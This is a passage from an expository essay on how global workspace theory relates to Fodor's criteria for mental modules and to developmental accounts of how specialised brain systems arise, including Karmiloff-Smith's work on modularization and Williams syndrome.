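# Learned specialists, Fodor's fixed-architecture criterion and global workspace theory

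## Fodor's modules and the global workspace

Global workspace theory, from psychology and neuroscience, tries to explain how a mind with many separate parts can act as a single system. It holds that specialised processes do most mental work, running in parallel and outside consciousness. These processes share results through a workspace, a store of small capacity whose contents become available to many of them at once. The psychologist Bernard Baars introduced the theory in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988). In *The conscious access hypothesis*, he traced its design to earlier computer models by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Newell's group had found that a common workspace let specialised "knowledge sources" solve problems together that none of them could solve alone, but it had not connected the idea with consciousness.

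The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the best-known account of specialised mental processes in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He described a class of processors, which he called modules, as roughly domain specific, innately specified, hardwired, autonomous and not assembled from simpler processes. Workspace theorists often call their own specialised processes modules too, but not necessarily in Fodor's sense. Here, *specialist* is a neutral term for any part of a system that does one kind of processing and can supply a workspace with results or use what the workspace sends out, regardless of the part's origin.

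### A name across the room

A person is reading a novel in a café. Baars and McGovern (1996), in *Cognitive views of consciousness*, pointed out how little of such a moment is conscious. The reader notices the page and perhaps the inner sound of the words, but probably not the touch of the chair, the monotonous background noise or the complicated syntactic work that each phrase requires. Specialists still handle all of these in parallel. Some parse the sentence, others register pressure on the skin, and others sort the sounds of the room into voices and words.

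Suppose someone near the door now says the reader's name. Each step in this scene corresponds to a part of the theory. Auditory specialists process the name just as they processed the chatter before it, and there is good evidence that this work does not need consciousness. *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) reports that auditory areas can respond to a rare odd sound in a sequence even during sleep or coma. A later response, to a break in the sequence's larger pattern, appears only in conscious listeners.

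The name then competes with the novel for entry to the workspace, because the workspace holds very little at a time. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) explain in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* that a representation can win either because the stimulus is strong or because attention amplifies it for its relevance to what the person is doing. If the person is waiting for a friend, for example, attention may amplify a quietly spoken name.

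In the neural version of the theory, which Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and their colleagues have developed since 1998, information enters the workspace through "ignition". A subset of neurons with long-range connections suddenly becomes active together and codes for one content, while inhibition suppresses the remaining workspace neurons. According to Mashour and colleagues, brain activity on noticed and unnoticed trials diverges about 200 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus, though researchers still dispute which of the brain waves around and after that time marks conscious perception.

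The broadcast then makes the name available to specialists that had no part in recognising it, so the reader can turn round, answer, work out whose voice it was and remember the moment afterwards. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives a similar example involving memory in *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*. Once he has recalled the name "Zhuangzi", he can say it aloud, type it, use it as a premise, picture the man or decipher a handwritten note with its help. The search that found the name ran in relative isolation, without filling his mind with German philosophers and rock bands.

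Baars and Dehaene go further and hold that being conscious *is* being broadcast in this way. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone can establish this for every possible mind, and notes that theorists disagree even about humans. Dehaene treats entry to the workspace as all-or-nothing, whereas Daniel Dennett's related view, "fame in the brain", allows a content to influence some processes and not others. These disputes can stay open here because the specialists are part of the architecture, which someone can accept without identifying consciousness with broadcast.

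### Four conditions for a workspace

Butlin and colleagues, a group of nineteen philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers, wanted to know what an artificial system would need in order to count as having a global workspace. They broke the theory into four conditions of increasing strength:

- GWT-1: there are multiple specialised systems that can operate in parallel.
- GWT-2: there is a workspace of limited capacity, which creates a bottleneck in the flow of information and calls for a selective attention mechanism.
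- GWT-3: there is global broadcast, so that information in the workspace is available to all the specialised systems.
- GWT-4: attention depends on the current state of the system, which lets the workspace query one specialised system after another in the course of a complex task.

"Limited capacity" in this list means that the workspace must hold less than the specialists feeding it can hold combined. If it could take in everything, the system would have nothing to select and no pressure to find compact representations that serve several specialists at once.

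A system can meet GWT-1 and GWT-2 while information flows through it in only one direction, from input specialists through a narrow workspace to output specialists. GWT-3 rules this out because a broadcast that reaches every specialist also reaches those that handle incoming sights and sounds, and can change how they process what comes next. GWT-4 adds control over a longer period. Butlin and colleagues give the example of planning a dinner party. A person looks in the fridge, recalls past meals, imagines how the food will taste and how the guests will get on, and then decides. The workspace maintains the goal throughout and passes queries and answers between specialists.

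Only GWT-1 describes the specialists themselves. It requires them to be specialised and able to work in parallel, but does not specify how they became specialised. GWT-3 indirectly requires them to be able to take input from the workspace, since they could not otherwise receive its broadcasts.

### Fodor's nine features

For decades before Fodor wrote, the dominant view in cognitive psychology was that perception is continuous with cognition, so that what people know and want affects what they see. Fodor thought this view conflated two ways in which a mental process can be smart. It can involve inference, and it can take account of what the person believes. Fodor (1985), *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, illustrates the difference with reflexes, which do neither. If a friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink, however sure you are that the friend would never hurt you. Fodor argued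 that perception does involve inference, because the brain must infer a great deal from the patchy information that reaches the senses, but that it is about as insensitive to the person's beliefs as a blink is.

The systems that work like this share a cluster of properties. Fodor listed nine, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), in an entry revised in 2025, explains them along these lines:

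1. Domain specificity: the system handles a narrow class of inputs, such as colours, faces or the sentences of a language.
2. Mandatory operation: the right stimulus sets it going and it runs to the end, whatever the person wants. An English speaker cannot hear spoken English as mere noise.
3. Limited central accessibility: only its final output reaches consciousness. A listener grasps what a speaker meant, without access to the stages in between.
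4. Fast processing: it takes half a second or less. People who repeat speech as they hear it typically lag by about 250 milliseconds.
5. Informational encapsulation: while it works, it cannot draw on information held elsewhere in the mind.
6. Shallow outputs: its results are cheap to compute and fairly general. Object recognition might deliver "dog" or "chair", but not "proton".
7. Fixed neural architecture: it runs on circumscribed circuitry that serves this system alone.
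8. Characteristic breakdown: damage can knock it out and leave nearly everything else intact, as in prosopagnosia, the loss of face recognition.
9. Characteristic pace and sequence of development: it matures on much the same timetable in everyone. In language, single words come at about 12 months and complex grammar at about 24.

Fodor's list includes hardwiring, in the form of fixed neural architecture, and innateness, in the form of a developmental timetable. Fodor thought this development unfolds from within and that the environment mainly triggers it. One can call the combination the fixed-architecture criterion: a module is innately specified and has its own hardwired neural circuitry.

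Fodor meant his account of modularity less strictly than his reputation suggests. He said that he was not trying to define his terms, and that whenever he called a system modular he meant "to some interesting extent". On the encyclopedia's reading, a system qualifies if it has most of the nine features to an appreciable degree, with encapsulation given the most weight. In the 1983 book Fodor called encapsulation "perhaps the most important aspect of modularity", and two years later he called it essential, with the other features tending to accompany it. For example, encapsulation tends to make processing faster because the system has less information to consult. There is no comparable link between encapsulation and innateness. By Fodor's own criteria, then, an encapsulated system that fell short on innateness or hardwiring could still be a module, though a less typical one.

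### Encapsulation and the Müller-Lyer illusion

Fodor explained encapsulation by comparing a module to a special-purpose computer with its own database. The module can use only the information in that database and current input from the senses. Some of the information available elsewhere in the mind must be inaccessible to it.

Fodor's shortest argument that perception works this way uses the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two horizontal lines are equal in length, but the one whose end fins open outwards looks longer than the one whose fins fold back over the line. It still looks longer after a viewer has measured both lines and found them equal, so the process that estimates length does not use what the viewer knows. Wanting the illusion to go away does not help either, which made sense to Fodor because "prejudiced and wishful seeing makes for dead animals."

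The argument is good, but it supports a modest conclusion. Fodor distinguished three possibilities, in which perception has access to none, some or all of a person's background knowledge. The illusion counts against the third, but it does not show where the boundary lies, and later findings have made the boundary harder to draw. Watching a speaker's lips changes the syllable one hears, which a defender of encapsulation can explain by saying that speech perception is a single system that uses both ears and eyes. But in the double flash illusion, people who see one flash and hear two beeps report two flashes, and no single specialised system is a plausible candidate for handling both, as the encyclopedia entry notes.

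Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer illusion varies between populations. Segall, Campbell and Herskovits reported in 1966 that adults in Western societies were more susceptible than adults elsewhere, and that hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari were nearly immune. Within a given culture, children before adolescence were more susceptible than adults. The philosopher Robert McCauley and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich concluded that years of visual experience shape the system that produces the illusion, and they took this as evidence against the idea that vision is innate. They added that nothing in the data shows a belief changing how the lines look at the moment of looking, and that the variation seems to arise during a critical stage of development. Defenders of Fodor can accommodate this kind of variation, since most accounts of innateness allow the environment some influence on how a system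 develops.

Even so, the case separates two properties that Fodor's list puts together: whether a process can use other information while it runs, and whether experience helped to build it. A visual system could be completely unable to use its owner's beliefs while it runs and still have been tuned by the surroundings in which its owner grew up.

### What workspace theorists mean by "module"

Fodor's theory and global workspace theory have a similar structure. In Fodor's theory, encapsulated input systems pass their conclusions to central systems, which use information of every kind to fix beliefs and make plans. In global workspace theory, specialists pass their results to a shared store that many other specialists can use. It would be natural to treat Fodor's modules as the specialists.

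Fodor's modules do not fit the global workspace very well. Fodor held that only the input systems, those for perception and language, are modular. He considered thinking and problem solving the clearest cases of unencapsulated processes. Yet workspace theorists count systems for memory, evaluation, planning and reasoning among those that exchange information through the workspace. Several of these would be excluded if every specialist had to be a Fodorian module. The modules also differ in size. *Hypothesis on the functional advantages of the selection-broadcast cycle structure*, a recent paper on the theory, gives vision, hearing, memory and language as examples of modules. Fodor's candidates were mostly much smaller, such as colour perception, the analysis of visual shape or the recognition of voices.

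Writers on global workspace theory have never settled on one term for its specialists. Baars's book has a section on "unconscious specialized processors", and Baars and colleagues (2013) refer to "distributed, specialized agents" in computational versions of the design. Mashour and colleagues describe the brain's specialists as "localized, specialized, and modular cortical areas", but do not tie "modular" to Fodor. Schwitzgebel uses the word "modules" but declines to commit himself to any strict interpretation of it, and adds in a note that full Fodorian modularity is not required. One of his examples illustrates this, since nobody is born with the process that turns the intention to type a word into finger movements.

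Butlin and colleagues state most explicitly that the systems in GWT-1 need not be encapsulated or have dedicated components whose functions exist before training. They reason that the theory is most plausibly about the process that integrates the specialists, so the exact character of the specialists matters less. They do allow that more independent and differentiated specialists might make a system a better candidate for consciousness. Schwitzgebel is one of the nineteen authors, so his note and their statement are not independent opinions. Both are interpretations of what the theory requires, and neither rests on an experiment testing how a workspace performs with a different kind of specialist.

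The loose use of the word shows that workspace theorists did not mean to commit themselves to Fodor's list, but a workspace might still need some of the features on it. Specialists must run at the same time as one another, deliver results that others can use, and take in what the workspace broadcasts. Some of Fodor's features might help with this. For instance, two processes that depend on the same circuitry might interfere with each other, and a specialist that keeps changing might send out results that the others can no longer use. Encapsulation, however, might be a hindrance if it stopped a specialist from using the broadcast while it worked. Can a specialist still do its job for a workspace if it is learned, shares its circuitry or changes over time?

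## What "innate" and "hardwired" require of a module

Before he said what a module was, Fodor set out five questions that one can ask about any cognitive system. Fodor put them roughly like this:

1. Is the system domain specific, or does it work across many subjects?
2. Is it innately specified, or does some kind of learning form its structure?
3. Is it a basic mechanism, or is it assembled from a stock of simpler processes?
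4. Is it hardwired, which means that it depends on specific, localised and elaborately structured neural systems, or does it run on tissue that could do other jobs equally well?
5. Does it work on its own, or does it share general resources such as memory and attention with other systems?

For a typical module, the first answer to each question applies. The questions about innateness and hardwiring make up the fixed-architecture criterion. The question about assembly helps explain why Fodor expected innateness and hardwiring to occur together.

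### Why Fodor expected the answers to match

Fodor illustrated assembly with two machines that can both carry out the instruction "add m to n". The first adds in a single step, perhaps by measuring a voltage, while the second performs a series of smaller operations. Both can run the same programs, so they have the same "virtual architecture", and a user could not tell them apart from the sums and answers alone. But only the first is hardwired for addition.

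Psychologists cared about this difference because, if complicated mental mechanisms consist of simple elements, learning might put those elements together from experience. Fodor thought this hope was misplaced. He agreed that one could build a sentence parser, a system that works out the grammatical structure of sentences, from simple computational elements, since a parser is a kind of computer. But he didn't think this showed that a child could build one from the information in what it hears. Here he sided with the linguist Noam Chomsky, who argued from the "poverty of the stimulus" that experience contains too little information to account for the structure minds have.

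People who think learning assembles mental mechanisms will expect the brain to start out fairly uniform, with experience altering connections here and there. Those who think mental structure unfolds from a genetic programme will expect a brain already divided into large specialised structures, and will see no particular reason why those structures should be assembled from simpler ones.

Fodor admitted that the reasoning was loose, "a matter less of demonstrative arguments than of elective affinities". He allowed that an innate system could consist of elementary operations, and that learning could produce elaborate and specific neural structure, but he thought neither was very likely. The link between innateness and hardwiring therefore rests on Fodor's 1983 judgement about likelihood, and evidence about how brains develop could overturn it.

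### Triggering and learning

Fodor used "innate" to mean that the environment triggers a module's development, not that the module is present at birth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts triggering with learning. A triggering experience sets off a development without supplying its content, whereas an experience people learn from gives them evidence or information about what they come to know. Chomsky compared triggered development to puberty, which children do not learn to reach, although they would not reach it without food.

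Some philosophers define innateness more strictly than Fodor, who allows that an innate system may need input to trigger it. Cain, in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, describes the nativist as someone who thinks that a body of knowledge is there at the start or develops without input from the environment. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke made a claim close to Fodor's about infants' knowledge of objects. She wrote that this knowledge may mature or be triggered by experience, "but learning and processing do not appear to shape it".

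Fodor also distinguished innate knowledge from innate mechanisms. When Chomsky said that children have an innate language faculty, he meant mainly that they innately grasp certain truths about what human languages can be like. An innate memory would be a mechanism. People can repeat back only about seven unrelated items because their memory has a limited capacity, not because they were born believing they should learn the first seven and forget the rest. Fodor pictured this mechanism, "with all possible crudeness", as a box that overflows. It could be innate even if everything stored in it was learned.

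The contrast between triggering and learning assumes that one can tell the two apart in a developing brain. Quartz and Sejnowski (1997) doubted this in *The Neural Basis of Cognitive Development*, arguing that the neural structures underlying development change on a large scale while a child acquires a skill, and that these changes may depend on the environment. If so, learning alters the structures that do the learning, and maturation is not a separate process that can be contrasted with it.

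### Does encapsulation require hardwiring?

Fodor argued that hardwiring and encapsulation are connected. A permanent connection between two neural structures lets information pass easily from one to the other, which gives the receiving structure access to that source that it does not have to others. A brain region with a few fixed inputs is therefore partly cut off from everything else. Thinking could not work this way, because almost anything a person knows may turn out to be relevant to a problem, so Fodor expected the neural structures behind it to be diffuse.

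This is a good reason to think that hardwiring encourages encapsulation, but a weaker reason to think that encapsulation requires hardwiring, because a system can restrict access to information in other ways. *What Are Modules and What Is Their Role in Development?* (Butterfill 2007) lists some of the rules software engineers follow to make large programs reliable, which include splitting the task among independent units, minimising communication between them, and preventing one unit's failure from bringing down the rest. Butterfill uses this argument, which he borrowed from the vision scientist David Marr, to explain why evolution might favour encapsulated systems. But units that follow these rules can run on one general-purpose processor, with no circuitry of their own.

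Encapsulation requires a lasting restriction on the information a module can access, but the information inside the module can change. In 1985 Fodor described a module's access to background information as "relatively rigidly and relatively permanently constrained". A person who ignores the radio while doing a crossword is not encapsulated from it, since she could start listening at any moment.

The mental lexicon, a person's store of words, is a useful case. In a commentary printed with Fodor's 1985 article, the psychologist Mark Seidenberg argued that word recognition is encapsulated. In his view, readers recognise a word using only what they know about words, and use the rest of the sentence afterwards to fit the word into its context. People recognise a word about a hundredth of a second faster after a related one, but Seidenberg put this down to connections within the lexicon. In his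 reply, Fodor referred readers to the commentary for support.

Neither of them noted that English speakers learn the words in their lexicon and go on learning new ones as adults. If Seidenberg was right, a system can be encapsulated while its contents are learned and still growing.

Fodor may not have been right about all word recognition. When a cough replaces the first sound of a word in "The *eel is on the axle", listeners hear "wheel", but they hear "peel" if the sentence ends in "orange". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this as a sign that speech perception uses context. The result is evidence against encapsulation, but it doesn't show that an encapsulated system would have to be innate.

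### Does hardwiring require innateness?

The answer depends partly on what "hardwired" means, and writers have used the word in several ways. On Butterfill's minimal reading, a module has a fixed neural architecture if it nearly always uses the same identifiable parts of the brain. These parts need not be next to each other. Face detection, for example, seems to involve at least three separate regions. A stricter reading, from Fodor's list, also requires circuitry that no other system uses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls strong localisation. Fodor sometimes meant that a system's physical organisation closely matches the steps of its program, as in the machine that adds in one go.

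On any of these readings, an adult's fixed and localised circuit could have come from genes or from years of experience. Fodor conceded this in principle, so inferring innateness from hardwiring requires evidence that learning does not in fact produce such circuits. Two of the psychologists who commented on his 1985 article thought practice could at least produce modules. One of them, Robert Sternberg, suggested that the real division is between automatic and controlled processes, and that people become experts in driving or physics partly by turning controlled processes into modules.

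### Four properties, and a parser as an example

The fixed-architecture criterion, then, combines several properties that could come apart. It helps to separate four of them:

- Origin: does the system's structure come from innate specification or from learning?
- Changeability: once the system has developed, does it stay as it is or can it still change?
- Dedication: does it have its own circuitry, or does it share circuitry with other systems?
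- Composition: is it basic, or does it consist of simpler processes?

A native speaker's sentence parser is a good test because parsing was one of Fodor's main examples of a modular process. In a 1984 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said that a parser for a language contains a grammar of that language.

A baby born to Japanese speakers but raised by English speakers ends up with a parser for English, so the grammar in the parser depends on what the child hears. In Chomsky's theory, as Fodor described it, the child uses the sentences they hear to choose among possible grammars, or to fix values that innate rules leave open. This fits poorly with the view that the sentences merely trigger the grammar. Fodor stressed that innate endowment and experience interact here "in virtue of their respective contents", which distinguishes learning from triggering.

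A nativist can reply that fixing a value from a short innate list is more like flicking a switch than like learning. The philosopher Gabriel Segal's notion of a "diachronic" module supports this reply. On his account, everyone shares the same underlying linguistic competence, and the language around the child determines which variant develops. The reply is reasonable for something like word order but much less plausible for vocabulary, since no innate list includes the sound of the English word for a dog. The parser may therefore have an innate framework, but it certainly contains a good deal of learned material.

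Anyone who calls the parser fixed has to say which part of it is fixed. Most adults keep the grammar of their first language, but their parsers have to handle new words. Someone who learns the verb "to podcast" over lunch can understand sentences containing it that afternoon.

It is harder to establish that a module has dedicated circuitry. In *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Carruthers (2004) points out that two modules can share parts and still fail separately, because an injury may cut some of the links in a system without destroying the shared parts. Agrammatism, in which brain damage destroys a person's command of complex syntax but can leave other abilities largely intact, therefore does not by itself show that syntax has circuitry of its own.

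*Rethinking Innateness* (Elman et al., 1996) describes a computer simulation by Virginia Marchman in which diffuse damage to an entire neural network impaired regular word forms more than irregular ones. An observer who saw only the errors might have concluded that a special component for regular forms had broken. A selective impairment alone therefore does not settle whether a parser has dedicated circuitry; evidence about what else the same circuits do is also needed.

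The remaining issue is composition. Understanding speech probably involves a succession of representations, first of sounds, then of words, then of syntax. A parser that handles even part of this work may well have parts of its own. But finding these parts would not show that learning had put them together, since an innate system can have parts too.

### Three ways for a system to be innate

Elman and colleagues, a group of developmental psychologists and neural network modellers, asked what it could mean in the brain for something about the parser to be innate. They distinguished innate constraints on representations, architecture and timing.

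Innate representations would require genes to specify the fine-grained pattern of connections in the cortex. On this view, only such a mechanism could give a child detailed innate knowledge of grammar. Architectural constraints are less specific and operate at different scales. They include the types and density of neurons in a region, the arrangement of its layers and its typical connections, and the pathways that join regions to one another and to the rest of the body. Timing constraints determine when developmental events happen, and small shifts can have large effects.

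Elman and colleagues concluded from two decades of research on vertebrate brain development that genes are very unlikely to specify individual connections in the cortex. They therefore held that positing innate representations is "rarely, if ever, a tenable position", and acknowledged that this might be the most controversial claim in their book. They did not think the mind starts out blank. One of their examples is a model of imprinting, the process by which a newly hatched chick becomes attached to an object. The model needs both a non-specific "subcortical" bias and a "cortical" learning system to produce the attachment.

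A parser could develop in a similar way. Genes might give a region a certain layered structure, connect it to the pathways for hearing and determine when it is most open to change. Because nearly every child hears speech from birth, a parser might then develop in much the same place and at much the same age in most children, without any innate rule of grammar. This possibility makes two items on Fodor's list, a regular timetable and a regular location, weaker evidence that grammar is innate. One would expect both if grammar were innate, but also if only architecture and timing were innate and children learned the rest from similar experience.

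The argument against innate representations depends on how one defines knowledge. Elman and colleagues equate it with representations, which depend on specific patterns of connections between neurons, but they accept that others may define it differently. A follower of Chomsky could reply that nobody knows how the brain stores a grammar, so nobody can be sure that an innate grammar would require such detailed innate connections. This reply has some force, but it only leaves innate grammar possible, without adding evidence for it. Innate architecture and timing are also enough for an innate mechanism like the memory in Fodor's example, which has innate limits but no innate beliefs.

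### Who dropped which requirement

By 2007, when Butterfill reviewed the literature, researchers disagreed about most of the important items on Fodor's list. Some still counted innateness among the features of a module and assumed that if modules exist, genes must specify the structure of the neural regions that implement them. Brian Scholl and Alan Leslie regarded encapsulation as the essence of modularity, while Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson denied that modules had to be encapsulated. Butterfill reports that the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith, who thought that modules can form gradually during childhood, called innateness "orthogonal" to modularity. She also co-wrote *Rethinking Innateness*, so her position and the book's are not independent.

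The neuropsychologist Max Coltheart proposed the simplest revision in *Modularity and cognition* (1999): a system is modular if and only if it is domain specific. Whether a given module is innate is then an empirical question. The advantage is that a researcher who discovers a learned, domain-specific system can report it as a learned module, whereas under a stricter definition it would not count as a module.

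Evolutionary psychologists had a different motive: many of them think the whole mind consists of modules, including the parts that reason and make decisions, and Fodor's list would exclude most of those parts. In *Modularity in Cognition*, Barrett and Kurzban (2006) define modules by functional specialization, meaning the particular job each one does. They compare modules to parts of the body such as skin, eyes and the liver, which are all specialized but have features that depend on their function, so it would be hard to write a checklist of features they share. They argue that, similarly, some specialized mental systems will be automatic or encapsulated and others will not.

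Barrett and Kurzban keep a condition about origin, but it differs from Fodor's. They hold that natural selection has shaped the developmental systems that build modules. On this view, experience can help build each module. Modules can also acquire new uses, because they accept any input with the right formal properties, including kinds of information they did not evolve to handle.

Carruthers, who defends a similar view, starts from an even looser notion, on which a module is an "isolable functional sub-component", like the tape deck in a hi-fi system sold in separate parts. He expects mental modules to be relatively encapsulated and often domain specific, but also to contain smaller modules, share parts and reuse whatever older resources were available. He treats whether the mind is modular as a separate question from whether its modules come from natural selection or from general learning,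 and gives further arguments for natural selection.

Carruthers also observes that most of the modules evolutionary psychologists propose are themselves systems for learning, which weakens the opposition between innate and learned. A desert ant that has found food works out the distance and direction back to its nest from its own movements and the position of the sun. This ability may be innate, but the ant has to learn where the food lies each time. Carruthers expects genes to channel the development of such systems "to some significant degree", which is a much weaker claim than that genes specify them.

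Butterfill was dissatisfied with all definitions of "module" that list properties. His main example is a study of rats by Ken Cheng. Disoriented rats use the shape of their surroundings to work out where they are, and ignore other cues that they use well at other times. Cheng proposed that they rely on a module that can process only geometric information. Butterfill objects that if "module" just means "encapsulated process", this proposal does little more than name the rats' limitation. A useful account of modules has to explain why their properties occur together.

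Butterfill himself suggested that modules carry out a special kind of computation, one that cannot take account of relations like "is good evidence for", which may depend on anything else the person knows. Such a process can be useful only if it deals with a narrow problem and a limited range of input, which would explain why modules tend to be domain specific and encapsulated. He called this a working hypothesis and admitted large gaps in the case for it. He knew of no connection between this sort of computation and genes or neurons, and he noted research suggesting that some of the best candidates for modules do not result from maturation. His account therefore does not explain why modules would be innate or hardwired.

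### Fodor's case for keeping the features together

Fodor could have accepted much of this, because he never offered his list as a definition. He claimed that the input systems form a natural kind, a class whose members share many interesting properties beyond those that define it. The class consists of the systems that present the world to thought, and Fodor argued from a range of evidence that these systems also tend to be encapsulated, fast, localised and innate. If he was right, a researcher who finds some of these features has reason to look for the others. Dropping innateness from the definition of "module" does not show that modules are ever learned.

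This is a better argument for the fixed-architecture criterion than any appeal to the meaning of the word, but its factual basis is open to dispute. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, whose criticisms the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argued that perceptual and linguistic systems rarely have the features on the list. Even if the features do cluster in human perception and language, we would need to know why before extending the claim to memory or planning, which a workspace also draws on. Encapsulation helps explain speed and automatic operation, and fixed wiring helps explain encapsulation. Innateness belongs to the cluster mainly because Fodor thought learning was unlikely to produce specialised wiring on a large scale.

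## How development builds specialists

Annette Karmiloff-Smith gradually came to think that modules may be a product of a child's development, rather than its starting point as Fodor held. She had trained in Geneva under Jean Piaget, who held that the same general mechanisms build every kind of knowledge. According to Thomas and Johnson's *Karmiloff-Smith from Piaget to neuroconstructivism*, in 1986 she still seemed to accept some innate modules and only added a second kind that arises during development. By 1992, in her book *Beyond Modularity*, she had given up the innate kind.

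Karmiloff-Smith (1994), in *Précis of Beyond modularity*, presented her position as a synthesis of Fodor and Piaget. She agreed with Fodor that infants have predispositions towards particular kinds of input, which give learning a small but important start. But she denied that these predispositions are modules, and argued that they become modules only through a slow process she called modularization.

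### From a slight bias to a module

Modularization begins with a highly interconnected brain. When a young infant sees a face or hears a voice, many regions respond, and few respond to only one kind of input. But the regions differ a little, for instance in their neurons' firing thresholds, density or timing of growth.

Such differences make a circuit slightly better at some jobs than at others. Karmiloff-Smith, in *Development itself is the key to understanding developmental disorders* (1998), called such circuits "domain-relevant" and used inhibition, the suppression of unwanted responses, as an example. If inhibition is domain-general, one mechanism serves the whole mind and a fault in it affects everything. If it is domain-specific, an infant has separate inhibitory mechanisms for language, movement and thinking about other people's minds, and each can fail alone. A domain-relevant mechanism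 lies between these, processing one kind of input best and others less efficiently.

As input arrives, circuits in effect compete to process it. In another of Karmiloff-Smith's examples, a circuit with a feedback loop suits sequences better than still pictures because it keeps a trace of what came a moment before. Speech is a sequence, so this circuit handles it a little better than its neighbours do. Practice on speech then adjusts the circuit's connections and increases its advantage, while other circuits stop processing speech or take on different tasks. Over months and years, fewer regions respond to speech, and those regions respond to fewer other kinds of input. By adulthood, some circuitry may be so specialized for language that damage to it impairs language and little else. The adult brain is then relatively modular, though no part of it began as a language module.

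Face recognition seems to develop this way. Karmiloff-Smith, Thomas and colleagues (2004), in *Exploring the Williams syndrome face-processing debate*, summarised brain-imaging studies in which young infants' brains responded in much the same way, across both hemispheres, to upright faces, upside-down faces, monkey faces and objects. With age, upright human faces came to engage mainly the right fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain. The initial bias may be a general preference for patterns with more detail in the upper half, roughly a T-shape, which newborns show and which faces fit. Since infants see faces all day and depend on the people they see, this crude preference could be enough to give a circuit a great deal of practice.

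Karmiloff-Smith also cited evidence about the cortex. In 1998 nobody had identified a gene active in only one cortical region, and the regions looked remarkably alike from birth to the age of six. She accepted that someone might find such a gene, but said researchers would still have to ask what it contributes during development. The reply is fair, but it means that her theory does not depend on the genetic evidence.

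### A network that divides its work

Adults with brain damage can lose the ability to recognise objects while still locating them, or the reverse. The two abilities depend on separate pathways through the visual cortex, and some neuropsychologists inferred that the pathways must be innate. Karmiloff-Smith answered with a computer model by Randall O'Reilly and James McClelland.

The model was a simple neural network with an input layer, a middle layer and an output layer. The middle layer contained two channels that received the same input and differed only in how quickly their activity changed. As the network learned, the fast channel came to represent where objects were, and the slow channel what they were. This makes sense because a moving object changes position from moment to moment but remains the same object. A fast unit can follow the position, while a slow one tends to average the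 positions out and keep what stays constant.

The two channels acquired their jobs through training rather than by assignment, so the model is a good demonstration that a tiny initial difference can grow into a difference of function. It demonstrates less about how separate circuits arise, since the modellers supplied two channels from the start. A simulation of this kind can show only that innate "what" and "where" pathways are unnecessary, and infants might still have them.

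### Why adult injuries say little about infants

Neuropsychologists look for double dissociations, in which one patient has lost ability A but kept B and another has lost B but kept A. From this they commonly conclude that A and B depend on different specialised circuits. In the 1990s several researchers applied the method to genetic disorders. Children with specific language impairment have trouble with grammar but otherwise seem to have normal intelligence. People with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic disorder, often speak fluently despite a low IQ. Steven Pinker treated the two conditions as a double dissociation of genetic origin, and so as evidence for innate modules.

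Karmiloff-Smith accepted the method for adults, at least for the sake of argument, but not for children. An injury to an adult removes part of a finished system, whereas a genetic change affects a system that is still developing. The change may alter many parts slightly, and other parts may compensate or be impaired as a result.

She compared this with a Costa Rican family in which half the members went deaf, beginning at about age 10. Geneticists traced the deafness to one mutation, and newspapers announced a gene for hearing. But the gene has a much more general function. It makes a protein that helps to organise the tiny fibres that keep cells rigid. The faulty protein works well enough in most of the body, but it causes deafness because the hair cells of the ear are unusually sensitive to a loss of rigidity.

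Something similar might happen in specific language impairment. Karmiloff-Smith suggested that an infant who is slow to process rapid changes in sound could later have trouble with grammar. She cited as support a study in which training on sounds alone also improved grammar. However, some teenagers and adults with the impairment have no detectable problem with sounds. She replied that the early problem may have affected their grammar and then disappeared. This is possible, but researchers can't check it in adults and would have to follow at-risk children from infancy.

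Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002) sharpened the dispute in *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?*, which reviewed neural network models of both kinds of impairment. They argued that the comparison with adult injury depends on the assumption, which they called Residual Normality, that development can go wrong in one place while the rest of the system develops normally. They thought nothing supported this assumption and that it biased which data researchers collected.

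One commentary, *How connectionist simulations fail to account for developmental disorders in children* (2002), defended Residual Normality outright. It argued that no developmental disorder had yielded evidence of a fundamentally different mental architecture, and that modular theories can describe how a child changes over time. In another, *Models of atypical development must also be models of normal development*, Westermann and Mareschal (2002) objected that the models were static and preferred networks that change their own structure as they learn. McClelland and Lupyan, in a *Commentary on Thomas*, went further than Karmiloff-Smith had in 1998 and denied that contrasting deficits justify inferring modules in general.

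Comparing the same disorders at different ages gives firmer evidence than arguing over models. Thomas and Johnson describe a 1999 study in which Sarah Paterson, Karmiloff-Smith and others compared Williams syndrome with Down syndrome. Adults with Williams syndrome had better language than adults with Down syndrome, but infants with the two syndromes did not differ in language. The difference had therefore appeared during development, though a researcher who saw only the adults might have concluded that Williams syndrome spares an innate language module and Down syndrome damages it.

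### Williams syndrome: normal scores, different processing

About one baby in 20,000 has Williams syndrome, which is caused by the loss of some 25 genes from one copy of chromosome 7. People with the syndrome typically have IQs in the 50s or 60s and serious difficulty with space, number and planning. Yet many teenagers and adults with it score in or near the normal range on standard tests of face recognition, so several researchers described them as having an "intact" face-processing module. A module that really did develop normally in a brain developing so unusually would seem to follow its own innate programme.

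Karmiloff-Smith suspected that people with Williams syndrome achieve their normal scores on face recognition tests in a different way. People can recognise a face by its features, such as the shape of the nose, or by its configuration, the distances between the features. Typical adults rely heavily on configuration for upright faces. Turning a face upside down disrupts this, so the resulting drop in performance, known as the inversion effect, is a rough measure of configural processing. Someone who matches faces by individual features could do well on a standard test and still show little inversion effect.

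Early results fitted this suspicion but came from small groups. In an unplanned analysis in 1997, Karmiloff-Smith found that ten adults with the syndrome did as well as people their own age on features but worse when they had to use configuration. Two years later, Christine Deruelle and colleagues found a weaker inversion effect in twelve people with the syndrome, aged 7 to 23.

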